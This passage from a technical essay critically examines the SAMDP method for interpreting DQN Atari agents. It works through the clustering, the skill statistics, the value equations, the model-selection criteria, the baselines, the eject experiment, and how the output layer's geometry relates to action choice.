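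‖x − μ_i‖² + d · e(x→i)

The term e(x→i) is the change in entropy from putting x in cluster i, and d is its weight. A state near a cluster boundary goes to whichever cluster keeps the transitions more predictable.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every state in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the pair of clusters with the lowest cost:

c(A,B) = (1 − λ) · (average distance between members of A and B) + λ · (change in entropy from merging them)

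The weight λ balances closeness on the map against predictable transitions. With 120,000 states, the algorithm would start with about 7.2 billion candidate pairs. The group used windowed k-means for its Atari models. Under either of the other methods, predictable transitions would be even weaker evidence about the network, because the algorithm would have formed the clusters to produce them.

### From clusters to skills

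Once every state has a cluster, the skills follow automatically. Baram and colleagues write a skill as:

σ_ij = ⟨c_i, π_ij, c_j⟩

The skill begins when the agent enters cluster c_i and ends when it reaches a different cluster, c_j. In between, the agent follows the skill's policy, π_ij. The researchers do not fix the skill's length in advance or specify its policy.

An ordinary option has its own rules for choosing actions and for stopping, so an observer can know from the first step which option is running. A SAMDP skill, by contrast, can be identified only when it ends. When the agent enters cluster A, nothing in the model shows whether it has begun the skill "A to B" or the skill "A to C". The DQN follows the same policy in both cases, so the difference must come from where in A the agent entered, from random actions, or from details of the game that are missing from the network's input.

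A skill's definition includes its destination, so the skill "A to B" leads to B with probability 1. The probabilities in a SAMDP therefore describe how likely the agent is to perform each skill after entering a cluster. Zahavy and colleagues call this the agent's SAMDP policy.

### Estimating probabilities, lengths and rewards

All the numbers in the model come from counting. Take a short recording in which each letter is the cluster of one game state:

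AAAA BBBBBB AAA CCCCC AAAAA BBBB

| Visit | Length | Next cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | B |
| B | 6 | A |
| A | 3 | C |
| C | 5 | A |
| A | 5 | B |
| B | 4 | none recorded |

Two of the three visits to A lead to B, so the probability of the skill "A to B" is 2/3. Its length is the average of 4 and 5, or 4.5 steps. The skill "A to C" has a probability of 1/3 and a length of 3 steps. B leads to A after 6 steps and C leads to A after 5, both with probability 1. The last visit to B adds no transition because the recording stops before the agent leaves.

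Counting steps instead of visits would give very different figures. Of the 12 states in A, nine are followed by another state in A, two by a state in B and one by a state in C. An aggregated MDP of the same play would therefore show A leading to itself three times out of four.

A skill's reward is the average of the total discounted reward from each of its visits. Baram and colleagues used the same discount factor as in training, which for DeepMind's DQN was 0.99. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on the third step of its first visit to A, and rewards of 1 on the second and fifth steps of its last visit. The discounted totals are 0.99² = 0.98 and 0.99 + 0.99⁴ = 1.95, so the skill "A to B" has a reward of about 1.47. To be comparable with the network's values, these rewards have to be clipped as they were in training.

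The SAMDP simplifies the semi-MDP formula by using one average length per skill. The original formula averages the discount γ^k over all the lengths that occur, whereas the SAMDP applies the discount for the average length. For lengths of 4 and 5, the results are almost identical. But if half the visits last 10 steps and half last 300, then with γ = 0.99 the average discount is 0.48, while the discount for the average length of 155 steps is 0.21. The SAMDP would then give less than half the proper weight to whatever comes after the skill. This could happen in a cluster where the agent sometimes gets stuck, as it did near the end of a Breakout screen.

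The group also ignored transitions after a visit of fewer than two steps, which they regarded as flicker, and removed transitions with a probability below 0.1. For example, if the agent leaves a cluster 20 times, going to B 12 times, to C seven times and to D once, the transitions to B (0.6) and C (0.35) stay, but the transition to D (0.05) is removed.

These filters make the graphs easier to read, but they can hide rare but important events. If the agent loses a life on one visit in 15, the graph will not show it. The threshold also limits every cluster to ten outgoing arrows. If a cluster's exits were spread evenly over 15 other clusters, they would all fall below the threshold and the graph would show no exits at all. Sampling error matters for arrows close to the threshold. If visits last two seconds on average, 120,000 states contain about 4,000 visits, or 200 for each of 20 clusters.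 A true probability of 0.1 would then typically be estimated at between 0.08 and 0.12, so whether that arrow appears depends on chance.

### Why the model has random transitions

Atari games run deterministically on the emulator, and Baram and colleagues begin their derivation by assuming that the agent's policy is also deterministic, so each game state has exactly one successor. Some clusters in the finished models still have several exits.

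The researchers give two reasons. First, the effects of the 5% random actions during recording build up over the length of a skill. Second, the clusters are approximate, so one cluster can contain situations that lead to different places, such as the maze's outward and return journeys. The model then represents the agent's different behavior in these situations as a random choice between skills.

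The second reason alone is enough to produce random transitions. In the lettered recording, the agent visits A, B, A, C, A, B. Suppose this is part of a fixed loop in which the agent always goes from A to B, back to A, then to C, and back to A. The play is deterministic, but over a long recording A leads to B half the time and to C half the time.

This example also casts doubt on an argument by Ben Zrihem and colleagues. They selected their model for low entropy, reasoning that because the game and the policy are deterministic, the underlying model should also be deterministic and have the lowest possible entropy. That holds for individual game states, but a model made of clusters can accurately summarise deterministic play and still have substantial entropy. Minimising entropy may favour clusters with convenient boundaries over clusters that match what the network represents.

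### Why the model need not be Markovian

In the same loop, the agent always goes to C if it entered A from B, and to B if it entered A from C. The SAMDP has only one set of probabilities for leaving A, so a simulation of it would often produce the sequence B, A, B, which never occurs in the actual play. Splitting A into two clusters would fix this, but only if the three numbers for each state differ enough for k-means to separate the two groups.

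According to a theorem by Kemeny and Snell, set out in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), merging states into clusters gives a process that is Markovian from every starting point if and only if all the states in a cluster have the same total probability of moving to each other cluster. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives the example of an imaginary country with sunny, rainy and snowy days, where the chance of sun tomorrow is the same after rain as after snow. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" therefore loses no information that helps to predict sunshine.

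Clusters of game states cannot meet this condition step by step if play is deterministic. Each state has a single successor, so its probability of moving to another cluster is either 0 or 1. If the agent stays in a cluster for several steps and then leaves, the probability of leaving is 1 for the last state of the visit and 0 for the earlier ones. The SAMDP avoids this problem by treating a whole visit as one move. This requires only the weaker condition that all the states through which the agent enters a cluster have the same probability of leading to each next cluster. The entry states in the fixed loop do not meet even this weaker condition.

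Baram and colleagues say they do not claim that their model is Markovian, and present it as an approximation that people can understand. Its accuracy will vary from cluster to cluster. Splitting the visits to a cluster by where the agent came from is a simple way to check it. If the agent moves from A to B after 20% of its arrivals from one cluster and 90% of its arrivals from another, the combined transition probability is inaccurate for both groups of arrivals.

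The missing guarantee matters most if someone uses the model to improve the agent's play. A plan made with correct models of a fixed set of options achieves at least the value calculated for it. Sutton and colleagues note that plans based on merged states generally lack this guarantee, even if the model's numbers are correct. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov and colleagues explain that merging states loses information about where within a merged state the agent will end up. A SAMDP may show that cluster A sometimes leads to a cluster with high rewards, but the agent may be able to reach it from only a few of the states in A.

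### The Breakout and Pacman graphs

Ben Zrihem and colleagues draw each SAMDP as a graph on top of the t-SNE map. Each cluster is a node, placed at the average map position of its states and illustrated with the average of their game frames. Lines between nodes represent skills, with a thicker end at the destination and a number for the probability. They also tried positioning the nodes by their connections, but found the map positions clearer.

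The average frames show at a glance how similar the screens in a cluster are. The ball or the player appears sharp if it is always in about the same place, and blurred if its position varies widely. An average can mislead when a cluster contains two distinct kinds of screen, because it shows both faintly, as if they occurred together.

In the Breakout graph by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, the average frames show where the ball is and which way it is moving. Cluster 10 has one main exit, and its average frame clearly shows the agent digging the tunnel on the left. Clusters 6 and 16 have more exits and confusing average frames, and the researchers conclude that the agent's skill there is much less well defined. A mixture of several situations in one cluster would explain both the extra exits and the blur, so clusters like these may reflect errors in the clustering more than the way the agent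 plays.

Baram and colleagues built a separate model for the same game and found the tunnel-digging option in the transitions between clusters 11, 12, 14 and 4. These numbers are arbitrary and do not match those in the other graph or on the hand-labelled map. Zahavy and colleagues judged that the automatic method had recovered most of the structure they had found by hand, so someone could obtain a similar picture without programming features for each game. Their agreement is not an independent check, though, because both sets of clusters come from t-SNE maps.

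In the Pacman graph, the average frames show where the player is in the maze. Cluster 19 corresponds to the top left and cluster 9 to the bottom right. Clusters 0 and 2 have more exits than most, and their average frames are less clear. Zahavy and colleagues conclude from the small number of transitions that the agent spends long periods in particular areas. The agent also collected each bonus brick within a narrow range of times, which supports this conclusion.

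Both graphs have few arrows. With 20 clusters there could be 380, but each cluster leads to only a few others. The Technion papers treat this as a sign that the clusters are well located in time. It is partly a result of the procedure, because the window discourages brief visits, Ben Zrihem and colleagues kept the model with the lowest entropy out of 160, and the filter deletes the rarer transitions. The game contributes too, because a ball or a player moves only a short distance between frames. Building SAMDPs from the raw-pixel and random-weight controls would show how many arrows to expect without learning.

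### Clustering artefacts and missing policies

Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters determine the skills, so any artefacts of the clustering method carry over. K-means always returns the number of clusters the researcher requests, even if the points form one even cloud, and it separates them with straight boundaries. If the agent repeats a smooth passage of play that lasts 60 steps and forms a long curve on the map, K-means might cut the curve into three pieces of 20 steps. The SAMDP would then contain one skill for getting from the first piece to the second and another for getting from the second to the third, each with a probability close to 1. These would look like the best-defined skills in the model, although the agent's behaviour doesn't change at the boundaries between the pieces.

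The researchers suggested that other methods, such as spectral clustering, might follow the shape of the data better and lead to better skills. Spectral clustering groups points through chains of close neighbours, so it can keep a long curve in one cluster. The merged paper lists it among the methods the group had tried by 2017, but the Atari models still use k-means.

Baram and colleagues also admit that the SAMDP offers little information about the policy within a skill. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish between an option, which includes a policy for choosing actions, and an option model, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward it will bring. A SAMDP skill includes rough versions of these predictions but doesn't describe the policy. For example, the SAMDP can show that the Breakout agent moves from one digging cluster to the next in a certain number of steps, but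 not how the agent moves the paddle. It also can't show whether two skills in different parts of the graph are the same behaviour, which Baram and colleagues left for later work.

The recorded Q-values could help explain why some visits to a cluster lead to B and others to C. A researcher could use them to list the preferred action for each state in the cluster and compare the two groups of visits. If the preferred actions differ between the groups from the moment the agent enters, the cluster probably combines two situations that the network treats differently. If they are the same until the agent takes a random action, the split is due more to chance.

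## Choosing a semi-aggregated MDP and testing it

One recording of play can produce many SAMDPs, depending on the number of clusters, the width of the time window and the random initialization of k-means. The Technion group scored its candidate models on four criteria and kept the one that did best overall. It then compared that model with the network's value estimates and with the scores of recorded games. One criterion and several tests depend on the value the model assigns to each cluster.

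### The value of a cluster

A cluster's value is the discounted reward the agent can expect after entering it:

v(c_i) = Σ_j P_ij · [R_ij + γ^(k_ij) · v(c_j)]

P_ij is the probability of the skill that leads from cluster i to cluster j, R_ij is its average discounted reward, and k_ij is its average length. The agent collects the reward for the skill and then, k_ij steps later, the value of the next cluster. This is the Bellman equation that Sutton and colleagues give for options, with clusters in place of states. If v lists the values of all the clusters and r lists their expected skill rewards, the equation becomes:

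v = r + γ^k P v

(I − γ^k P) v = r

v = (I − γ^k P)^(−1) r

I is the identity matrix, and γ^k P is the matrix of probabilities with each entry multiplied by the discount for its skill.

Baram and colleagues, Ben Zrihem and colleagues and Zahavy and colleagues all print a plus sign instead, as (I + γ^k P)^(−1) r. That formula solves v = r − γ^k P v, which subtracts future reward. Suppose cluster A always leads to B after 10 steps with a reward of 2, B always leads back to A after 5 steps with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99:

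| Sign in the formula | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Minus | 20.75 | 20.74 |
| Plus | 7.83 | −6.45 |

The loop earns 3 points of reward every 15 steps, or 0.2 per step, which is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20 if it continues indefinitely. The minus sign gives values close to that. The plus sign cannot be right because it gives B a negative value although every reward is positive. The plus sign also conflicts with the greedy policy formula in the same papers, which adds future value. Readers cannot tell from the printed equation how the group's program calculated the published values.

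Deleting rare transitions can distort the values too. Suppose the filter removes 5% of the exits from each cluster without rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The model then behaves as if each skill had a 5% chance of ending all later reward. With the same skill rewards, the value of A would fall from 20.75 to about 12.8.

### Four criteria

| Criterion | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
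| Value mean square error (VMSE) | ‖v_DQN − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v_DQN‖ | low |
| Inertia | Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − μ_j‖² | low |
| Intensity factor (2016 version) | Σ_j (P_jj / Σ_i P_ji) | high |
| Entropy | −Σ_i n_i · Σ_j P_ij · log P_ij | low |

VMSE measures how far the model's values are from the network's. For each cluster, v_DQN is the average of the network's value estimates over the states in it. If these averages are 20 and 10 for two clusters and the model gives 18 and 11, the VMSE is √5 / √500, or 0.1. Despite its name, VMSE is a relative distance, since the formula doesn't average the squared errors or square the final result.

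Inertia is the sum that k-means is designed to minimise, so selecting for low inertia favours compact clusters. Adding clusters tends to lower inertia. Using a time window tends to raise it, because some states are then assigned to a cluster other than the one with the nearest centre.

The intensity factor compares steps that stay within a cluster with steps that leave it. P has to count single steps here, because a skill always ends in a different cluster. In the lettered recording used earlier, 21 of the 26 steps stay and 5 leave. The two 2016 papers divide staying steps by leaving steps, so a higher value is better, whereas Zahavy and colleagues divide leaving steps by staying steps, so a lower value is better. As simple ratios of totals, these would be 4.2 and 0.24. Both versions favour long visits, but using one formula with the other's rule for which values are better would select the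 models with the shortest visits.

The 2016 formula is also biased towards models with more clusters. Each cluster's probabilities of staying and leaving add up to 1, so every denominator is 1 and the formula just adds up the probabilities of staying. With 15 clusters and visits of 40 steps, the total is about 14.6. With 25 clusters and visits of only 20 steps, it is about 23.8, which is treated as a better score.

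The entropy criterion, where n_i is the number of states in cluster i, favours clusters with predictable exits. Only VMSE measures how well the model matches the network's predictions, while the other three criteria measure how simple the model is.

The group justified this mixture by the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest description of the data. *Model Selection in Markovian Processes* (Hallak, Di-Castro and Mannor, 2013) shows that the usual version, which balances the likelihood of the data against the number of parameters, can choose the wrong model. In its example, a process with three states always jumps to one of the other two with equal probability, and only one state gives no reward. A model with a single state wrongly allows two zero rewards in a row, but after T steps its likelihood is about 0.53^T, higher than the true model's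 0.5^T, because its likelihood depends only on the rewards and the true model's only on the transitions. The SAMDP criteria avoid this error because they do not use likelihood, but they come with no proof that they find the right clusters.

### Choosing among 77 settings

The group tried every number of clusters from 15 to 25 with every window size from 1 to 7, 77 combinations in all. It found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. It therefore set the limits for readability, so a final model with about 20 clusters is no evidence that the network sorts states into about 20 groups.

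To combine the criteria, the group ranked all the models on each one. It looked for a model that came first on every list, then for one in the top two of every list, then the top three, and so on until it found one. Suppose three of the candidates have these ranks:

| Model | VMSE | Inertia | Intensity factor | Entropy | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
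| R | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The rule selects Q because it is the first model to appear in the top four of every list. It always selects the model whose worst rank is best, even if that model is not first on any list. It also does not account for the size of the differences between scores, so a model with a VMSE of 0.11 could rank 30 places below one with 0.10 if many others fall between them.

For Breakout, Baram and colleagues found a trade-off between compact clusters and simple transitions. Widening the window simplified the transitions and kept the agent in each cluster for longer, but it also spread the clusters out. Inertia is therefore better with narrow windows, and the intensity factor is better with wide ones. The selected window is a compromise between the criteria, so it does not establish a natural time scale for the agent's behaviour.

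### The comparison with random clusters

The group next compared the chosen model with 10,000 models made from random clusters. Baram and colleagues report that none scored better "for any of the evaluation criteria", but the 2017 version changes "any" to "all". The first wording suggests that no random model beat the chosen one on even one criterion, while the second could mean only that none beat it on all four at once, which is a much weaker result.

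Random clusters are easy to beat because they ignore time. If each state goes to one of 20 clusters at random, the next state falls in the same cluster only one time in 20, and the average visit lasts 1.05 steps. The exits spread evenly over the other 19 clusters, adding log 19, or about 2.94, to the entropy for each state, while a cluster with two equally likely exits adds only 0.69. All the random centres lie near the middle of the data, so the inertia is close to the 360,000 of a single cluster containing all 120,000 states.

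Clustering the states by time alone could beat the random models on two of the criteria. If someone cut the recording into 20 consecutive stretches of 6,000 states, each stretch would lead only to the next, so the entropy would be zero and the visits extremely long, although the clusters would contain no information about the network.

VMSE has a different weakness. Each random cluster is a fair sample of the whole recording, so the network's average value is nearly the same in all of them. If the network's estimates are right on average, a random model that keeps all its transitions should give every cluster about that value. Its VMSE would be close to zero even though its clusters don't distinguish one kind of state from another.

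The group's filters would prevent this. They ignore visits shorter than two steps, which make up 95% of visits to random clusters. They also delete transitions with a probability below 0.1, and each exit from a random cluster has a probability of about 0.05. If the group applied these filters to the random models, almost no transitions would have survived, and the filters alone could explain a poor VMSE.

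### Baselines that keep the order of play

A better baseline would preserve the order of play and break only the connection being tested. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) notes that an older permutation test in astronomy shuffled all the points in a series, which destroyed the series' temporal structure. When neighboring points are similar, *infomeasure-rs* (2026), a paper on statistical software, recommends shuffling whole blocks or rotating one series relative to the other.

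For a SAMDP, the blocks could be visits to clusters. A researcher would cut the recording wherever the agent changes cluster and shuffle the pieces. The clusters would stay as compact and the visits almost as long, but the order of the clusters would be random. If the real model had a much lower entropy than the shuffled ones, long visits alone could not explain its predictable transitions.

Rotating the cluster labels would test whether the clusters match differences in reward. The researcher would shift the labels along the recording by, say, 20 minutes, so that each label falls on a different moment of play. This would hardly change the transitions between labels. If the clusters are informative, they should account for much more of the variation in later reward before the shift than after it. VMSE would be a poor measure here, because the shifted clusters could all have similar values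 and still score well.

The length of the recording limits this test. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns that small shifts leave slowly changing signals almost aligned, and that short recordings allow too few independent shifts. If play stays similar for about a minute, 120,000 states allow only about 130 clearly different shifts. The smallest p-value the test could support would then be roughly 1 in 130, not the 1 in 10,000 that the random models seem to allow.

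Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they look for neurons whose firing follows the value of an action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018) proposes comparing a neuron's firing with the values from its own session and with those from other days. In simulations, the threshold for a significant result rose well above the usual one, because slow changes in both signals created chance correlations. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), a reply, also says that these slow changes make a genuine link hard to demonstrate. For DQN, the equivalent test would pair the clusters from one game with the rewards from another. Breakout games pass through similar stages, so some match would probably remain, and only a match stronger than that would count as evidence for the clusters.

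The chosen model also had an advantage over the random models because it was the best found in a search over 77 settings. In a fair comparison, the raw-pixel and random-weight controls would go through the whole procedure, including the search, so that they receive the same smoothing and selection.

### Comparing the model's values with the network's

In the first of three tests of fit, the group plotted each cluster's SAMDP value alongside the network's average value. Zahavy and colleagues judged the two very similar, and Baram and colleagues described a high correlation. But a high correlation does not guarantee a low VMSE. If every SAMDP value were half the network's, the correlation would be perfect but the VMSE would be 0.5.

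The test is partly circular, because the network's value is one of the three numbers used to form the clusters. The SAMDP's values can still differ from the network's, since they are calculated from recorded rewards and transitions. But clustering partly by value produces clusters with widely different average values, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Repeating the test with clusters based only on the two map coordinates would show how much this matters.

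DQN's training also helps the model fit, because it pushes the network's predictions to satisfy the Bellman equation. If the predictions satisfy it well for individual states, their averages will roughly satisfy it for many groupings of states. A good match is therefore better evidence that the network predicts the agent's rewards accurately than that the researchers chose the right clusters.

The two values also differ in timing, because the SAMDP value applies when the agent enters a cluster, whereas the network's value is averaged over the whole visit. Suppose a visit lasts 100 steps and the only reward is 1, on the last step. The correct value is 0.37 on entry but averages 0.63 over the visit, so even a perfect model and a perfect network would give different values. Averaging the network's values over entry states alone would remove this mismatch.

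### Greedy skills and high scores

The second test asks whether the skills that the model rates most highly go with high scores. In each cluster, the greedy policy picks the skill with the best combination of immediate and later reward:

π_greedy(c_i) = argmax_j [R_ij + γ^(k_ij) · v(c_j)]

For each recorded game, the group measured the share of the agent's exits from each cluster that followed the greedy skill. If the agent left cluster A ten times in a game and took the greedy skill eight times, the share for A is 0.8. The group then correlated each cluster's share with total reward across games. The correlation was positive for most clusters, which the group took as support for the model's consistency.

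If the model and the scores come from the same games, a positive correlation is almost inevitable. A skill gets a high value in the model because a lot of reward followed it in the recorded games, and the games with a lot of reward are the ones that contain such skills. Hallak and colleagues had warned about a similar problem, building states from the dynamics of a process and then estimating those dynamics from the same data. With 100 games, chance can also easily shift a correlation by 0.1, so small positive values mean little.

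A positive correlation also does not show that the agent would score more if it always chose the greedy skill, since that skill may be possible from only a few states in a cluster.

In the 2017 version of the third test, Zahavy and colleagues derived the greedy policy from one set of games and tested it on another. They built one transition matrix from the k highest-scoring test games and another from the k lowest-scoring. The greedy policy correlated more strongly with the matrix from the high-scoring games. They repeated the comparison for several values of k.

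This is better evidence than the second test because it uses separate test games, but the length of the games could still explain part of the difference. A Breakout game that ends before the tunnel opens contains no transitions between clusters with the ball above the bricks. The matrix for low-scoring games would have empty rows for those clusters, which could reduce its correlation with the greedy policy even if the agent had made the same choices in the clusters that both groups visited. Comparing only the clusters that both groups visited often would solve this problem.

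### The eject experiment

The group also tried to use a SAMDP to recognise games that were going badly. The idea comes from shared autonomy, in which a machine hands control to a person at critical moments. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Build a SAMDP from 100 training games.
2. Estimate one transition matrix, T⁺, from the k best training games and another, T⁻, from the k worst.
3. Follow each of 60 test games through the model by assigning every state to the nearest cluster.
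4. Eject the agent as soon as its transitions are more likely under T⁻ than under T⁺.
5. Compare the average score of all the test games with the average of those that were never ejected.

For example, if three transitions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 under T⁺ and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 under T⁻, their likelihoods are 0.06 and 0.10, so the program ejects the agent. Baram and colleagues give these scores:

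| Game | All test games | Games without ejection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The average score rose because the bad games were left out of it. The group called this a performance gain, but nobody took over the ejected games and the agent did not play any better. If four games score 100, 200, 300 and 600, the average is 300. Leaving out the first raises the average to 367 without changing any game's score.

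The Breakout averages also show that the program ejected many games. Scores cannot be negative, so raising the average from 293 to 400 required ejecting at least about 16 of the 60 games, even if every ejected game scored zero. If the program ejected half of the games, those averaged 186. A person on call would have had to take over often, sometimes in games that were going reasonably well.

The gains in Breakout and Seaquest do support a narrower claim, that the sequence of clusters helps to predict a game's score, even in games that were not used to estimate the transition probabilities. Ejecting games at random would leave the average score unchanged in the long run. This is the most useful evidence in the papers that a SAMDP captures a regular feature of play. The reported gain of 11 points in Pacman is less convincing, because if individual scores typically varied by 100 points, removing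 20 of the 60 games at random would often move the average by about 9.

It is also unclear how the method would work during live play, because t-SNE cannot place new states on an existing map. If the group mapped the training and test games together, the test games influenced the map, although their scores did not.

A more demanding experiment would have a person or a second agent take over each game after the first agent is ejected, and record the final score. It should also record how early each warning came, since a warning just before the last life is lost is of little use. The SAMDP would need to beat simpler alarms, such as ejecting the agent when its score is low for that point in the game or when the network's value estimate drops.

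### Predicting new play

Researchers who simulate molecules build very similar models and have developed stricter tests for them. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, describe how a Markov state model reduces each frame of a simulation to a few numbers, clusters the frames and counts the transitions over a fixed delay τ. One standard check uses the eigenvalues λ_i of the transition matrix to calculate how long the slowest changes take:

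t_i(τ) = −τ / log λ_i(τ)

If the model is Markovian, t_i does not depend on the delay. An eigenvalue of 0.8 for a delay of 10 steps gives a t_i of about 45 steps. For a delay of 20 steps, the eigenvalue should be 0.8², or 0.64, which gives 45 again. If it is 0.7 instead, t_i rises to about 56, so the clusters leave out something about the past that affects the future.

The Chapman-Kolmogorov test checks a model's predictions over more than one move. The researcher multiplies the transition matrix by itself and compares the result with what happens two moves later in the data. For a SAMDP, each move can be a skill. In the earlier loop of A, B, A and C, the model predicts that two moves after B, the agent will be in B half the time and in C half the time. In the recording, the agent is always in C, which shows that the model leaves out needed memory of where the agent was before.

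Bowman, in his part of the roundtable, uses the first of these checks mainly to reject very bad models, and regards quantitative comparison with experiments as the real test. For a SAMDP, the closest equivalent is to predict the rewards in new games. Hallak and colleagues had already proposed a suitable score:

RE_d = (1/T) · Σ_t (r_(t+d) − predicted reward)² + a penalty for the number of states

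The model predicts the reward d steps ahead from the current state and action, and the score measures its error. In a simulation with 20 true states, this kind of score worked best among the criteria compared, while likelihood-based scores led to too many states as the data grew. The score would let us test a SAMDP of a DQN against rewards the agent collected instead of the network's own estimates. The SAMDP should at least predict those rewards better than the average reward for that point in a game does.

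Bowman's laboratory also typically makes predictions with thousands or tens of thousands of small clusters, then merges them into a model with tens of states for people to study. The Technion group used 15 to 25 clusters for both purposes. A researcher could instead test a SAMDP with 1,000 clusters and merge them only to draw the graph. But with 120,000 game states, each cluster would contain 120 on average, often from just a few visits, so estimating the transitions reliably would require a much longer recording.

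## What the groupings reveal about how the network chooses actions

The network moves the paddle left or right based on Q-values, which its output layer computes from the activations. Even a SAMDP that predicted new games accurately would not explain why the network moves left in one frame and right in the next. The algebra of the output layer determines what states with similar activations must have in common and where they can differ.

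### What similar activations guarantee

For any one action, the Q-values of two states differ by at most the length of w_a times the distance between the states' activations. Subtracting one Q-value from the other cancels the constant b_a, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives this limit.

A similar limit holds for the value V(s), the highest Q-value in the state. Suppose s has the higher value and a is its best action. The value of s′ is at least Q(s′,a), so the two values differ by no more than the two Q-values for a. If W is the length of the longest weight list, then:

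|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ W · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

For example, if W is 0.5 and the activations of two states are 2 apart, their values differ by at most 1.

This derivation doesn't depend on training, so the same limit applies to a network with random weights. There, the difference between two Q-values is typically the limit divided by √512, or about 4% of it, whether the states are close together or far apart. States ten times closer together therefore tend to have Q-values ten times closer too. A map of the untrained network, coloured by its own Q-values, would also show smooth patches of colour, so the smooth colouring of the DQN maps is weak evidence of learning.

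A better test would be to colour the points by the discounted, clipped reward the agent went on to collect. Successive frames have almost the same future reward, so the comparison should use neighbours from different episodes. If such neighbours had similar future rewards on the trained network's map but not on the random network's, training would be the likely reason for the similarity.

DeepMind's Space Invaders map contains stronger evidence, because some neighbouring screens had different bunkers. States with similar values need not have similar activations, so the trained network could have kept these screens far apart. The evidence still depends on comparisons with the raw pixels and a random network, since bunkers cover few pixels and a random network might barely respond to them. If a state's nearest neighbour in the trained layer is only its 5,000th nearest in both controls, training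 must have brought the two together.

These distances can be connected with older theory on state abstractions, which are rules for grouping states. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a network's hidden features can be treated as such a rule, and its remaining layers as a function that assigns values to the groups. In a DQN, only states with identical activations form a group in this strict sense. The clusters on a map are much larger, and the network may treat states in the same cluster differently.

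### Opposite actions at the same value

Suppose the last hidden layer has three units and the agent can move left or right. The weights are w_left = (1, 0.1, −0.1) and w_right = (1, −0.1, 0.1), and the constants are zero.

| State | Activations | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 0.5, 0) | 20.05 | 19.95 | 20.05 | left |
| 2 | (20, 0, 0.5) | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.05 | right |
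| 3 | (23, 0.5, 0) | 23.05 | 22.95 | 23.05 | left |

States 1 and 2 have the same value and are only 0.71 apart, but their best actions are opposite. States 1 and 3 have the same best action but are 3 apart. An algorithm that clusters by closeness and value would put states 1 and 2 together and might separate state 3. Its clusters would reflect how well the game is going, but would mix states with different best actions.

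The activations do guarantee the same action within a certain distance. The action gap G(s) is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in state s. If D is the length of the largest difference between two actions' weight lists, the best action in s is also the best in any state s′ for which:

‖h(s) − h(s′)‖ < G(s) / D

In the example, G is 0.1 and D is 0.28, so the best action in state 1 is guaranteed to remain best out to a distance of 0.35. This reaches the midpoint between states 1 and 2, where left and right tie. A researcher could calculate this distance for every recorded state and count how many of the state's 30 nearest neighbours lie within it. If few do, the neighbourhoods that t-SNE preserves are too large to guarantee that their members share a best action, although they still may.

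The output layer also limits how clusters can relate to decisions. If two sets of activations both give left the highest value, so does any average of them, so each action has a single region of activation space with flat boundaries. A game with four actions has at most four regions, but the Technion models have 15 to 25 clusters. Several clusters must therefore share a region, and a boundary between regions can run through a cluster.

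Zahavy and colleagues suggest that grouping states lets the network learn a specific policy for each part of the map. The output layer applies the same weights to every state, so any difference in policy between clusters has to come from the activations. Zahavy and colleagues also acknowledge that the best policy can change abruptly between similar states. They suggest this could explain why networks like DQN lack pooling layers, which summarise small areas of an image and lose some information about position.

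### How small the action gaps are

Such near-ties are common in Atari games, where each decision covers only a fifteenth of a second. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that the average action gap, the difference in value between the best two actions, is about 0.04 in Seaquest, where the average value is about 15. These figures come from Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimated values. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying all future reward by one decision would lower a value of 15 by 1%, or 0.15. The average action gap is about a quarter of that reduction.

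A map coloured by value cannot show such small differences. If 256 shades cover values from 0 to 30, each shade spans about 0.12, three times the average gap of 0.04. The gap also has almost no influence on the SAMDP clusters. If the values have a standard deviation of 5, normalisation shrinks the gap to 0.008.

Networks can even have the same values but different action gaps. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating brings an immediate reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of leading to a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better by a small margin, ε. The usual Q-value for eating assumes that the agent eats once and then abstains. Bellemare and colleagues instead assume that the agent keeps eating for as long as it remains in the same state, which increases the gap to:

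ε / (1 − γ/2)

With γ = 0.99, the gap nearly doubles, but the best action is still to abstain. The state's value therefore stays at zero, and maps of the two solutions would have identical colours.

For Atari, they used a related method called advantage learning, which lowers the training target for an action in proportion to how far its Q-value falls below the best one:

new target = old target − α · (V(s) − Q(s,a))

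The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. With exact Q-values, this rule preserves the value of the best action in every state while widening the gaps. On a recorded game of Space Invaders, it produced much larger gaps than DQN and lower values, which the researchers considered more realistic. Over 60 games, it scored significantly better than DQN in 37 and worse in one. The size of the gaps therefore seems to affect play, though the change in values could account for some of the improvement.

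Wang and colleagues went further and built the distinction between value and preference into the network. Their dueling network has one stream of layers for the value of the state and another for the relative merit, or advantage, of each action. It combines them as:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − average of A(s,a′) over all actions a′

In Enduro, a driving game, saliency maps for the value stream highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage stream responded strongly only when a car was directly ahead. Saliency maps have the weaknesses that Atrey and colleagues documented, but the contrast suggests that the network can use some parts of the screen to estimate a state's value and others to choose an action.

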